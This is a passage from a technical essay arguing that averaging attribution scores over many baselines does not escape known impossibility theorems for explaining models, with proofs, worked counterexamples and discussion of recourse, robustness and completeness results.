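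Defenders of these methods reasonably reply that the scores should change with the baseline, because the baseline is part of the question. Chen, Lundberg and Lee argue this with a mortality example much like that of the 67-year-old man. A 74-year-old man's physical activity also counts for much more when he is compared with other older men instead of the general population. They recommend forming such groups by clustering people on features that they cannot change, such as age and sex. In a deletion test on older men, baselines from the matching cluster did clearly better than baselines from the general population. This was to be expected, because the test replaced features with the means of older men, but it is a reasonable check if the user wants a comparison with older men.

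The reply works for a user who has such a comparison in mind, but it weakens the most common reason for averaging. Someone who averages over black, white and random images because none of them seems right has no particular comparison group in mind, so the average mixes the results of several comparisons they didn't set out to make. Fitness weights make this worse because they give each explained image its own mixture of baselines, so the scores of two images no longer refer to the same comparison.

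Even with a well-chosen group, the comparison can't be used as advice. The 74-year-old's large score for physical activity reflects the full difference between him and the other men, with other features changing along the way. Whether walking a little more would lower his predicted risk depends on the model's output for an otherwise identical man who does so.

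## The impossibility theorem already covers averaged attributions

Whether the 74-year-old should walk more is a question about local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues studied how well attributions can answer such questions in general. Their main theorem, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. If the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, no such method can guarantee a better answer than random guessing. Averaged attributions satisfy both properties, so the theorem applies to them as it stands.

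### From a question to a test

The theorem treats a question about the model as a choice between two hypotheses. Let $\mathcal F$ be the model class, the set of models that the user considers possible before seeing the attribution. The null hypothesis $H_0$ and the alternative $H_1$ are non-overlapping subsets of $\mathcal F$, and the user wants to know which one contains the model. Write $f_x(t)$ for the model's output when feature $j$ takes the value $t$ and every other feature keeps its value in the input $x$.

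In recourse, $H_0$ contains the models whose output is higher on average just above the present value than just below it:

$$\mathbb E\big[f_x(T)\mid x_j\le T\le x_j+\delta\big]>\mathbb E\big[f_x(T)\mid x_j-\delta\le T\le x_j\big].$$

$H_1$ contains the models for which this inequality fails. The user chooses the distribution of $T$, which might be uniform. For a loan applicant, $H_0$ means that raising the feature is better than lowering it.

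In the spurious-feature test, $H_0$ contains the models that do not respond to the feature at all within the neighbourhood, and $H_1$ those that respond by at least some amount $\varepsilon>0$:

$$H_0:\ \sup_{|t-x_j|\le\delta}|f_x(t)-f_x(x_j)|=0,\qquad H_1:\ \sup_{|t-x_j|\le\delta}|f_x(t)-f_x(x_j)|\ge\varepsilon .$$

The gap between 0 and $\varepsilon$ spares the user from having to detect arbitrarily faint responses.

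The user sees only the attribution. A test is a rule $h$ that turns the list of scores into a probability of rejecting $H_0$. One obvious rule for recourse is to reject "raising is better" whenever the feature's score is negative. Specificity and sensitivity measure how well the rule does on the least favourable model of each kind:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \mathrm{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in H_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

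A perfect test would score 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects $H_0$ with probability 0.3 gets a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and any other biased coin also gives two numbers that sum to one. The theorem is that no rule does better:

$$\mathrm{Spec}(h)\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}(h)\quad\text{for every test }h.$$

So if a rule is right at least 90% of the time on every model in $H_1$, it is right at most 10% of the time on some model in $H_0$.

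### The two assumptions

The theorem needs some of the baseline distribution to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input:

$$\Pr_{B\sim\mu}\big(|B_j-x_j|>\delta\big)>0 .$$

This is a weak condition. If $\delta$ is a change of 1,000 in income, the condition holds if at least one person in the background data has an income that differs from the applicant's by more than 1,000.

Averaging makes the condition easier to meet, because only one of the baselines has to be more than $\delta$ away in feature $j$. Adding baselines therefore never takes a feature out of the theorem's scope, and it can bring one in. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a black pixel explained against a black image, because the pixel's score is always zero. Adding training images to the baselines, as a remedy for that zero, brings the pixel within the theorem's scope.

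The other assumption is that the model class contains enough piecewise linear functions, meaning functions made of straight segments. For the argument below, it is enough that the user can't rule out models of the following kind. The model depends on feature $j$ alone. Inside the neighbourhood it follows some piecewise linear function $g$, which shows the behaviour in question, such as rising, falling or staying flat. Outside, it continues in a straight line with a slope that may take any value. In symbols, $\mathcal F$ contains $f(z)=f_j(z_j)$ with

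$$f_j(t)=\begin{cases}g(t) & |t-x_j|\le\delta\\ g(x_j+\delta)+s\,(t-x_j-\delta) & t>x_j+\delta\\ g(x_j-\delta)+s\,(x_j-\delta-t) & t<x_j-\delta\end{cases}$$

for every real number $s$. The number $s$ is the rate at which the output changes as the feature moves away from the neighbourhood, in either direction. Neural networks with ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$, can represent all such functions if they have enough units, since their outputs are piecewise linear anyway.

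Neither assumption limits the number of baselines or how the user picks them. The theorem holds for any $\mu$, and the definitions of SHAP and Integrated Gradients that Bilodeau and colleagues use allow any $\mu$. These definitions include averages over many baselines, which is easy to miss because elsewhere "Integrated Gradients" nearly always means the version with one baseline. Expected gradients is the case in which $\mu$ is the training distribution. If a user averages over 100 rows drawn from the training data, $\mu$ is the uniform distribution on those rows, and the theorem still applies. The baselines may also depend on the input, as when a user picks the applicants most similar to the one being explained, provided they don't depend on the model.

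### The proof

The idea is to build models that behave differently near the input but get identical scores.

Linearity reduces the problem to one feature. In the models above, every feature other than $j$ contributes the constant function 0, so by completeness its score is $0-0=0$. The score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$ and $\mu_j$, the distribution of feature $j$'s values among the baselines.

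Completeness then fixes the score, as in any additive model:

$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb E\big[f_j(B_j)\big].$$

Every complete and linear method gives this number.

What remains is to choose the slope $s$. For a baseline value $B_j$, let $D=\max(0,\,|B_j-x_j|-\delta)$ be its distance from the neighbourhood, and let $C$ be the nearest point of the neighbourhood, which is $B_j$ itself if the baseline lies inside. By construction, $f_j(B_j)=g(C)+sD$. Substituting this gives

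$$\Phi_j=g(x_j)-\mathbb E[g(C)]-s\,\mathbb E[D].$$

Suppose we want the score to equal some number $c$. Then

$$s=\frac{g(x_j)-\mathbb E[g(C)]-c}{\mathbb E[D]}.$$

The assumption about the baselines guarantees that $\mathbb E[D]$ is positive, so the equation has a solution for every $g$ and $c$ as long as the mean distance is finite. Any local behaviour can therefore occur with any score.

To prove the bound, we choose a model $f_0$ in $H_0$ and a model $f_1$ in $H_1$, with outer slopes that give both the score $c$. Their lists of scores are then the same, so the rule $h$ rejects $H_0$ with the same probability $q$ for both models. The specificity of $h$ is at most $1-q$ because of $f_0$, and its sensitivity is at most $q$ because of $f_1$, so the two sum to at most one.

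With a single baseline $b$, $\mathbb E[D]$ is $|b_j-x_j|-\delta$. With a thousand baselines, it is the mean of a thousand such terms, with any negative terms replaced by zero. Since none of the resulting terms is negative, the mean is positive if at least one of them is. Averaging therefore changes a coefficient in a linear equation with one unknown but leaves the equation solvable.

### Three baselines and two opposite models

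Let the input be $x=0$ with $\delta=0.5$, and let the baselines be 1, 2 and 3 with equal weight. Their distances from the neighbourhood are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so $\mathbb E[D]=1.5$. We want a model that rises near the input, $g(t)=t$, and scores 0. All three baselines lie to the right, so $g(C)=0.5$ for each, and the formula gives $s=(0-0.5-0)/1.5=-\tfrac13$. The model is

$$f_0(t)=\begin{cases}t & t\le 0.5\\ 0.5-\tfrac13(t-0.5) & t>0.5.\end{cases}$$

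Its mirror image $f_1=-f_0$ falls near the input. A third model, the constant 0, ignores the feature.

| Model | Near the input | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Mean output | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | rises | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| $f_1=-f_0$ | falls | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| constant 0 | flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Raising the feature from 0 to 0.4 raises the output of $f_0$ by 0.4, lowers the output of $f_1$ by 0.4, and leaves the constant model's output unchanged. A user who sees the score 0 can't tell which of these will happen. Two other numbers users often have, the output at the input and the mean output over the baselines, don't help, because both are 0 for all three models.

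The same construction works for scores other than zero. For a score of 5, the outer slope must be $-\tfrac{11}{3}$ for the rising model, $-3$ for the falling one and $-\tfrac{10}{3}$ for the flat one. In the flat case, the outputs at the baselines are $-\tfrac53$, $-5$ and $-\tfrac{25}{3}$, with mean $-5$, so the score is $0-(-5)=5$. A watermark can therefore get a large score even if the model does not react to it within the neighbourhood.

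One might hope to expose $f_0$ and $f_1$ by using other baselines, and this does work for these two models. With the baselines 1, 2 and 4, the outputs of $f_0$ are $\tfrac13$, 0 and $-\tfrac23$, so it scores $+\tfrac19$ and $f_1$ scores $-\tfrac19$. But now a different pair of models scores zero, with outer slopes of $-\tfrac{3}{11}$ and $+\tfrac{3}{11}$. Every baseline distribution that meets the assumption has such a pair:

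| Baselines | $\mathbb E[D]$ | Outer slope at which the rising model scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | −1/3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 11/6 | −3/11 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | −1/4 |
| 1, 2, …, 1,000 | 500 | −1/1,000 |
| 0.25 (weight 99%) and 3 (weight 1%) | 0.025 | −10.1 |

Replacing the single baseline 2 with the three baselines 1, 2 and 3 changes nothing. With a thousand widely spread baselines, the model that makes the average fail is gentler than before, since after rising to 0.5 it only has to fall by one thousandth per unit. In the last row, nearly all the baselines lie inside the neighbourhood, and a model that makes the average fail needs a steep slope, which a user might have grounds to rule out.

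Keeping all the baselines inside the neighbourhood would avoid the theorem, since the score would then depend only on local behaviour, but that alone would not make the score useful. With the baselines −0.25 and 0.25, the models $t$ and $-t$ both score zero, for the same reason that Gaussian noise around the input cancelled the slope in the earlier linear model.

### What happens in trained networks

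A proof that misleading models exist does not show that training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran both tasks on real data. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on datasets including a table of wine quality ratings and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each network, they computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores for various features, then compared test results based on these scores with the network's actual behavior near the input.

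Such a test needs a threshold at which the score changes the verdict. Each threshold gives two rates: how often the verdict is right when the alternative holds, and how often it is right when the null holds. Plotting these pairs of rates gives an ROC curve, on which random guessing is the diagonal. Most of the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to the diagonal. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the classes are unbalanced. If a network is flat in a feature at 80% of inputs, someone who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues report that the accuracy of the attribution-based verdicts did not beat this kind of guessing either.

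They describe the curves as what the theory prescribes, which is a little too strong. The theorem bounds the worst case over a model class, while an ROC curve shows rates over particular networks and inputs, so a method could satisfy the theorem and still have an excellent curve. The experiments are better read as separate evidence that the problem is common in practice. The smallest advantage over guessing that a curve can rule out depends on the number of cases behind it. With 100 cases of each kind, for example, a rate near one half would have a standard error of about 0.05, or more if several cases came from the same network.

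What the curves show about averaging depends on the baselines each method used. A poor SHAP curve is a poor result for an averaged attribution if SHAP used a set of background rows. Integrated Gradients usually uses a single baseline, and in that case its curve does not show how expected gradients would have done. Bilodeau and colleagues do not report comparing one baseline with many for the same method, so the experiments do not measure what averaging itself contributed.

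Newer work has not closed this gap. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) includes a method called Expected Gradients in a benchmark of attributions to the internal components of language models. This version replaces numerical integration with random sampling along the line between an input and its paired counterfactual, so it estimates the same quantity as Integrated Gradients with the counterfactual as the single reference.

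*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It compares several methods' attributions for sparse-autoencoder features, which are patterns extracted from a language model's internal activity, with the effects of intervening on those features directly. Most of the associations between scores and measured effects were not significant after statistical correction. Agreement between two attribution methods did not indicate that either agreed with the interventions, so a user can't validate SHAP by checking it against Integrated Gradients. Attributions for individual examples kept some advantage in predicting the direction of an effect, but averaging removed it. Because that averaging was over examples rather than baselines, the finding is at most suggestive here.

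### How much a worst case matters

One objection to the theorem is that specificity and sensitivity are very severe measures. Suppose a model class contains 50 models that rise near the input and 50 that fall, and a score separates the rising models from the falling ones, except for one of each that share a score. A rule that answers "falls" for the shared score is right about 99 of the 100 models. Yet its specificity is 0, because it gets that one rising model wrong, and its sensitivity is 1, so by the theorem's standard it is no better than random guessing.

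The objection is correct about what the theorem establishes. The theorem is about guarantees and does not give the share of realistic models for which a score misleads. (Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result for random polynomials, which belongs with the discussion of assumptions.) But the objection would justify relying on averaged attributions only if the misleading models were rare or strange, and there is little sign that they are.

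These models are simple. The model $f_0$ can be written as $t-\tfrac43\max(0,\,t-0.5)$, which a network can compute with three ReLU units, two for the term $t$ and one for the bend. Its mirror image needs the same three units with the output weights reversed, so a preference for simple models gives no reason to favour one over the other.

Nor does anyone have to design a model around the baselines to get the same effect. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use the function $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features uniform between −1 and 1, to explain why a SHAP value of zero at one input doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. Cosine averages to zero over this range, so the averaged score of $x_1$ is just $\cos(2\pi x_1)$:

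- at $x_1=\tfrac14$ the score is 0, and the output is falling at its steepest rate, $-2\pi$;
- at $x_1=\tfrac34$ the score is 0, and the output is rising at its steepest rate, $+2\pi$;
- at $x_1=0$ the score is 1, its maximum, and the slope is 0.

So even for a smooth function with no interactions, a point where the function rises steeply can get the same score as one where it falls steeply, and the highest score can go to a point where small changes have almost no effect. Any model whose output rises and then falls in some feature will tend to have pairs of inputs with the same score but opposite slopes.

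A hospital or bank that relies on a score for recourse needs a reason to believe the score is right for its own model. The theorem rules out completeness and linearity as that reason. The hospital or bank needs an assumption that excludes models like $f_0$ or $f_1$ and holds for its own model.

A different line of theory points the same way. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees, and gradients are not informative about differentiable functions. The second result is a useful warning, because the plain gradient might look like the way out. It is not complete, and it does separate $f_0$ from $f_1$, with slopes of 1 and −1 at the input. But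 it would fail for a model that rises up to 0.01 and falls from there to 0.5. (*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), despite its name, proves something else, about the ranking of correlated features.)

### Reading a curve instead of a score

Enouen and Liu come closest to a rebuttal, arguing that a SHAP value is a height, not a slope, and that "gradient-like tests for SHAP are ill-posed". This is a fair defence of the method, but accepting it means conceding the theorem's practical point, since people do ask about recourse.

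They propose moving feature $j$ through its whole range while keeping the other features fixed, computing the SHAP value at every step, and plotting the result, which they call the trace. They prove that if the model class has no feature interactions, the trace is enough to settle any hypothesis about the model, so all the tests in the impossibility paper become easy. They add that this does not conflict with the negative result, which concerns the score at a single input.

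Enouen and Liu work with conditional SHAP, but the corresponding fact for averaged attributions takes one line. In an additive model, let $x'$ be the input with $x_j$ changed to $t$. The baseline term is the same at both inputs and cancels:

$$\Phi_j(f,\mu,x')-\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f_j(t)-f_j(x_j)=f(x')-f(x).$$

For additive models, the difference between two averaged scores is exactly the change in output, so the trace works. But it adds little, because the user could have evaluated the model at $x$ and $x'$ and subtracted. That takes two evaluations and no baselines, and the answer is correct for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about repeated evaluations.

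When features interact, the trace can be wrong where the direct query is right. In the product model $x_1x_2$, the averaged score of $x_1$ changes at the rate $\tfrac12(x_2+\mathbb E[B_2])$ as $x_1$ increases. At the input $(2,3)$, with the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(4,1)$, this rate is $\tfrac12(3+0.5)=1.75$, which has the right sign but is smaller than the true slope of 3. If the mean of $x_2$ over the baselines were −5, the rate would be −1, and the trace would fall while the output rose.

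To test whether a model is close enough to additive for this not to matter, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data and seeing whether it matches the original. In their experiments it often did not. An additive model predicted the type of forest cover from elevation, soil and similar features with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for an ordinary neural network. For identifying bird species from photographs, the figures were 33.2% and 65.0%.

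### Methods that the theorem does not cover

Conditional SHAP falls outside the theorem, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave it to future work. It satisfies completeness but not linearity when the features are correlated. Take a model $f(x)=f_1(x_1)$ that has a second feature available but never uses it. Let $m$ be the mean of $f_1(X_1)$ over the whole population, and $m'$ its mean among people who share the present value of $x_2$. The Shapley formula gives

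$$\phi_1=f_1(x_1)-\tfrac12(m+m'),\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(m'-m).$$

The score of $x_2$ depends on the function of $x_1$, which violates linearity. If the features are independent, then $m'=m$ and the second score is zero. Conditional SHAP then equals an averaged attribution, so the theorem applies again.

The method can still fail when the features are correlated. The proof had one mean to adjust, so it needed one free slope. Now there are two means, $m$ and $m'$, but a model can have two free slopes, one on each side of the neighbourhood. Suppose both features have a standard normal distribution with correlation $\rho$ strictly between 0 and 1, the input has $x_1=0$, and $x_2$ is positive. Each mean is then a constant plus the right-hand slope times the mean distance by which $X_1$ lies beyond the neighbourhood on the right, plus the left-hand slope times the same quantity on the left. In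 the whole population, the two distances are equal by symmetry. Among people with the present value of $x_2$, who tend to have a positive $x_1$, the right-hand distance is larger. The two equations are therefore not multiples of each other, so some pair of slopes solves them for any desired $m$ and $m'$. A rising, a falling and a flat model can again all receive the same two scores. This special case does not prove a general theorem about conditional SHAP, but it makes correlation a poor reason to trust the method.

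Weighted Integrated Gradients, which sets its weights by masking pixels, is also outside the theorem because its baseline distribution changes with the model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this method fails, but that doesn't prove that it works.

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, which ranks a language model's internal components by how much the model's output depends on them. The method replaces some components' activity with activity from a different input, measures how far the output departs from the original, and adjusts the ranking by gradient descent to keep that difference small. They give two reasons for the exemption. The first is that adding a constant to all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged, so completeness does not constrain the method. This reason is weak on its own. Subtracting the mean score from every entry of a complete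 and linear attribution makes it incomplete, but any verdict based on the new scores can also be computed from the original ones, so the theorem's bound still holds.

Their other reason, which they call much more substantive, is that the user specifies a loss and the method optimises it directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended. During training, the method runs the model with components altered and observes its output, so its ranking draws on information that a completed list of averaged scores does not contain. But that information is only about the interventions in the training loss, so a ranking that identifies which components the model needs in order to keep its answer does not show what would happen if one of them changed slightly.

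## Other impossibility results, and what averaging does to each

In addition to the limits Bilodeau and colleagues proved, at least four other papers show that an attribution cannot have certain desirable properties all at once. Averaging over baselines would avoid such a result if it made one of the result's premises false. Apart from a few special cases, it does not do this for any of the four, though averaging over retrained models does help with one of them.

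### Recourse and robustness

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) require an attribution to point towards recourse and to be robust, meaning that people with nearly identical features get nearly identical attributions.

Suppose a person with features $x$ can change them by a distance of at most $\delta$ and wants to raise the output by at least $\tau$. Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs within reach that achieve this. An attribution $\varphi$ is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ is not empty,

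$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x)\quad\text{for some }\alpha>0\text{ and some }y\in T(x).$$

This requirement is lenient because the attribution may have any length, may point to any change that works, and may be anything for a person who has no recourse. Robustness means that $\varphi$ is continuous in $x$. The theorem is that, for almost any way of measuring the person's gain from the outputs before and after the change, some continuous model has no attribution with both properties.

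The model $f(x)=x^2$ shows why. Let $\delta=1$ and $\tau=0.5$:

- a step of 1 to the right changes the output by $(x+1)^2-x^2=2x+1$, which is enough if $x\ge-0.25$;
- a step of 1 to the left changes it by $1-2x$, which is enough if $x\le0.25$.

Where the full step fails, shorter steps fail too, so the attribution must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point can succeed by moving in either direction, but an attribution of zero doesn't indicate a direction.

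The problem also occurs outside textbook functions. Fokkema and colleagues built an automatic check for identity photographs that scores each photograph by the squared difference in average brightness between the person and the background. For one rejected photograph, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad gave every pixel an attribution of 0, although darkening the background would have helped it pass.

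The theorem applies to any averaged attribution that is continuous. An average over a fixed, finite set of baselines is continuous if each single-baseline attribution is, because a weighted sum of continuous functions is continuous. For infinitely many baselines, the same conclusion follows from the dominated convergence theorem if, in addition, a single random variable with a finite mean bounds the size of the scores for all inputs near $x$. Choosing new baselines for each input, such as the ten nearest training rows, can make the average discontinuous, but this loses robustness and gives no reason to expect better recourse.

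In practice, the averaged score does much worse than the theorem requires. For the function $x^2$ with baselines −1, 0 and 1, the mean output over the baselines is 2/3, so the averaged score is $x^2-\tfrac23$, which changes sign at about ±0.82.

| Present value | Averaged score | Direction that works | Does the sign agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.82 | positive | left | no |
| −0.82 to −0.25 | negative | left | yes |
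| −0.25 to 0.25 | negative | either | yes |
| 0.25 to 0.82 | negative | right | no |
| above 0.82 | positive | right | yes |

The averaged score fails on an interval and an entire half-line, which is more than the single point of failure that the theorem guarantees. The score is the output minus a constant, so in a symmetric model it has the same sign at $x$ and $-x$, where recourse usually lies in opposite directions. Adding baselines changes only the constant. The same is true of Fokkema and colleagues' counterexample for Integrated Gradients, $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, so the counterexample holds for any choice of baselines.

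### Returning a set of options

Averaging is an especially bad way to combine advice about recourse, because the mean of several correct answers can be wrong. Fokkema and colleagues consider a classifier that rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1. A person at the centre who can move slightly further than 1 will be accepted whichever direction they take. The average of all these directions is the zero vector, which leaves the person at the centre, where they are still rejected.

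They therefore suggest, as a preliminary idea, returning a set with many or all of the directions that provide recourse. Robustness would then mean that the set changes continuously, which depends on what the set lists. In the $x^2$ example, a list of the sufficient moves within reach changes abruptly at $x=-0.25$, where a step of 1 to the right first becomes enough. A list of target values that ignores the limit on reach changes smoothly. The person needs a value of at least $\sqrt{x^2+0.5}$ or at most $-\sqrt{x^2+0.5}$, and these limits are ±0.71 for someone at 0 and ±0.87 for someone at 0.5. The person can then judge which target is achievable.

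A list of single-baseline scores is also a set, but its members need not be valid options. At $x=-2$, the baselines −1, 0 and 1 give the scores 3, 4 and 3. If one ignores the baselines and reads the scores as directions, all three are wrong. Building a set of valid options requires searching the model for changes that work.

For some models a single attribution is enough. If the goal is acceptance by a classifier, the output is continuous and the accepted region is convex, the arrow from $x$ to the nearest accepted point is both recourse sensitive and robust. For other goals, the set of sufficient inputs may depend on $x$. Fokkema and colleagues show that the same arrow still provides recourse if this set is closed and varies continuously with $x$, and that the arrow is continuous wherever the nearest point is unique. In the $x^2$ example the nearest point is not unique at 0, which has one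 on each side. For models with one feature, they show that if no input already meets its goal, a robust and recourse-sensitive attribution exists exactly when every input that has recourse can be assigned a direction that provides it, left or right, such that the two groups do not touch.

These conditions guarantee that a suitable attribution exists, but the averaged attribution may not be suitable. Suppose $f(x)=x$, applicants are accepted at 0 or above, and the baselines have mean 1. An applicant at −0.5 needs to increase $x$ by 0.5. The averaged score is $-0.5-1=-1.5$, which has the wrong sign even though this is one of the simplest recourse problems.

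### Completeness against locally constant scores

A network of ReLU units is linear on each of many small regions, or pieces. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) argues that an attribution should reflect this by satisfying a property it calls weak dependence. Within one piece, where $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the scores must stay constant and depend only on $w$ and $b$. The plain gradient has this property, but the paper proves that no attribution can combine it with completeness in general.

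Completeness in the usual sense conflicts with weak dependence. Weak dependence keeps the scores fixed while $x$ moves within a piece, but completeness requires their sum to equal $w\cdot x+b-\mathbb E[f(B)]$, which changes unless $w=0$. The baselines affect this sum only through the constant $\mathbb E[f(B)]$, so averaging over more of them does not remove the conflict.

Srinivas and Fleuret actually use a weaker notion of completeness. It only has to be possible to calculate $f(x)-f(b)$, by any formula, from the two points and the scores at each. Their proof counts parameters. With $D$ features, a linear piece has $D$ slopes and one constant, but the attribution has only $D$ numbers. So two different linear functions must get the same scores, and no formula can then recover the outputs of both. (Strictly, the counting argument needs the scores to depend continuously on the parameters, since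 there are badly discontinuous ways to encode $D+1$ numbers in $D$.)

The proof carries over to a baseline distribution with a small change. Let $q$ be the share of baselines on the same piece as the input, $m$ their mean, and $r$ the contribution of all other baselines to the mean output. Then

$$f(x)-\mathbb E[f(B)]=w\cdot(x-qm)+(1-q)\,b-r .$$

Suppose two models differ only on the input's piece and get the same scores there. Since $r$ is the same for both, a recovery formula can work only if the rest of the right-hand side also agrees for every $x$ in the piece. The slopes must therefore agree, and then so must $(1-q)b$. If $q<1$, the two models are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ. If $q=1$, the constant cancels and the slopes alone are enough.

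So the conflict disappears only if every baseline lies on the same linear piece as the input. Srinivas and Fleuret note this exception for a single baseline, and adding baselines can only make it rarer. Their other exception, networks without bias terms, still holds after averaging if the formula may use the scores at all the baselines.

The paper illustrates the conflict with a function that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1+x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise. The table adds a second baseline, $(3,3)$, to the paper's $(0,0)$.

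| Input | Slopes there | Scores from (0, 0) | Scores from (3, 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | (2.5, 3.5) | (−4.5, −1.5) | (−1, 1) |
| (2, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | (−3, −1) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| (4, 4) | (3, 1) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (6.5, 3.5) |

All three inputs are on the same piece, where the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. At $(2,2)$, the two features tie under the original baseline, but after averaging, $x_2$'s score is three times $x_1$'s. At $(1.5,1.5)$, averaging gives $x_1$, the more influential feature, a negative score. The scores from the baseline $(3,3)$ alone are not misleading, because that baseline is on the same piece as the inputs, so each score is exactly a slope times a displacement.

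Their way out is to return more numbers. For a ReLU network with bias parameters $\beta$,

$$f(x)=\nabla_x f\cdot x+\nabla_\beta f\cdot\beta ,$$

so they keep the input gradient and add one score for each bias. Together these satisfy both requirements without a baseline. For the earlier example $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, where the gradient is zero, the full-gradient method gives the input a score of 0 and the leading constant 1 a score of 1, which accounts for the whole output. A user interested in small changes can read the gradient and ignore the rest. The guarantee is lost when the extra scores are folded back into one heat map, as Srinivas and Fleuret do for images and acknowledge.

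### A good fit, but only somewhere

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat an attribution as a simple model $g$, usually linear, fitted to $f$ around the input. They show that eight methods work this way, including Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP values) and the plain gradient. The methods differ in the loss they minimise and in the distribution of points over which they fit $g$, called the neighbourhood.

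Their "no free lunch" theorem uses $d$, the smallest worst-case loss that any $g$ in the chosen class can achieve over the whole input space. For every fitted $g$, however well it does in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest loss is at least $d$. The proof takes this other neighbourhood to be the line from $x$ to the input where $g$ fits worst. It doesn't depend on how $g$ was obtained, so the theorem still applies when $g$ comes from averaging. The theorem is trivial if $f$ is itself in the class, because then $d=0$.

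This is the mildest of the four results. It leaves open the possibility of an excellent fit in the one neighbourhood that the user cares about. For an averaged attribution, the baseline distribution determines where the fit is good. For Integrated Gradients, draw a baseline $B$ and a position $\alpha$ on the line to the input, and let $V$ be the list of displacements times slopes at that point. For any fixed list of scores $w$,

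$$\mathbb E\|V-w\|^2=\mathbb E\big\|V-\mathbb E[V]\big\|^2+\big\|\mathbb E[V]-w\big\|^2 ,$$

so the best choice is $w=\mathbb E[V]$, which is the averaged attribution. It is a least-squares fit over all the lines between the baselines and the input. Each new baseline adds a line, and its weight sets how much that line counts.

Only a small part of this neighbourhood may be near the input. If a baseline differs from the input by $r$ in feature $j$, the share of the line between them that is within $\delta$ of the present value is $\delta/r$, or 1 if $r\le\delta$. In the product model at $(2,3)$, both baselines differ from the input by 2 in $x_1$, so for $\delta=0.1$ only 5% of the fit concerns values in that range. Baseline Shapley values use inputs that mix present and baseline values, so they don't measure the effect of a small change unless some baseline value is close to the present one.

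The fit also fails to return the coefficients of even a linear model, because it is a fit to displacements times slopes. Han and colleagues confirmed this for a zero baseline with a linear regression of life expectancy on 20 national statistics. The gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the coefficients, while Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP recovered the coefficients times the inputs. The researchers point out that dropping the displacement factor from Integrated Gradients, which leaves the mean slope, would solve this.

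Mean slopes still describe the lines more than the input. Take $f(t)=t^2$ at $t=2$, and compare three straight lines through the point $(2,4)$:

| Slope taken from | Slope | Largest error between 1.9 and 2 | Largest error between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the gradient at 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 4 |
| baseline 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 1 |
| baselines 0 and 1, averaged | 2.5 | 0.14 | 1 |

No straight line has an error below 0.5 everywhere between 0 and 2. The gradient is most accurate near the input and least accurate far away, and the average lies between the slopes along two long lines.

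Han and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change being better. When they set those features to zero, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and similar methods did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. For continuous data, they recommend methods like the gradient and SmoothGrad, or the modified Integrated Gradients, with a neighbourhood that suits the purpose. For recourse, this neighbourhood is the set of points within $\delta$ of the input.

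### When retrained models disagree

If two features are strongly correlated, retraining a model with a different random seed can change which of them gets the higher score. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. The scores here are overall importances, such as a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over many inputs. The three terms have particular meanings:

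- faithful: if a model gives $j$ a higher score than $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$;
- stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model;
- complete: the ranking decides every pair, which has nothing to do with scores adding up to a difference in output.

The premise, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model scores $j$ higher and another scores $k$ higher. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say $j$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $j$ first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the model that scores $k$ higher.

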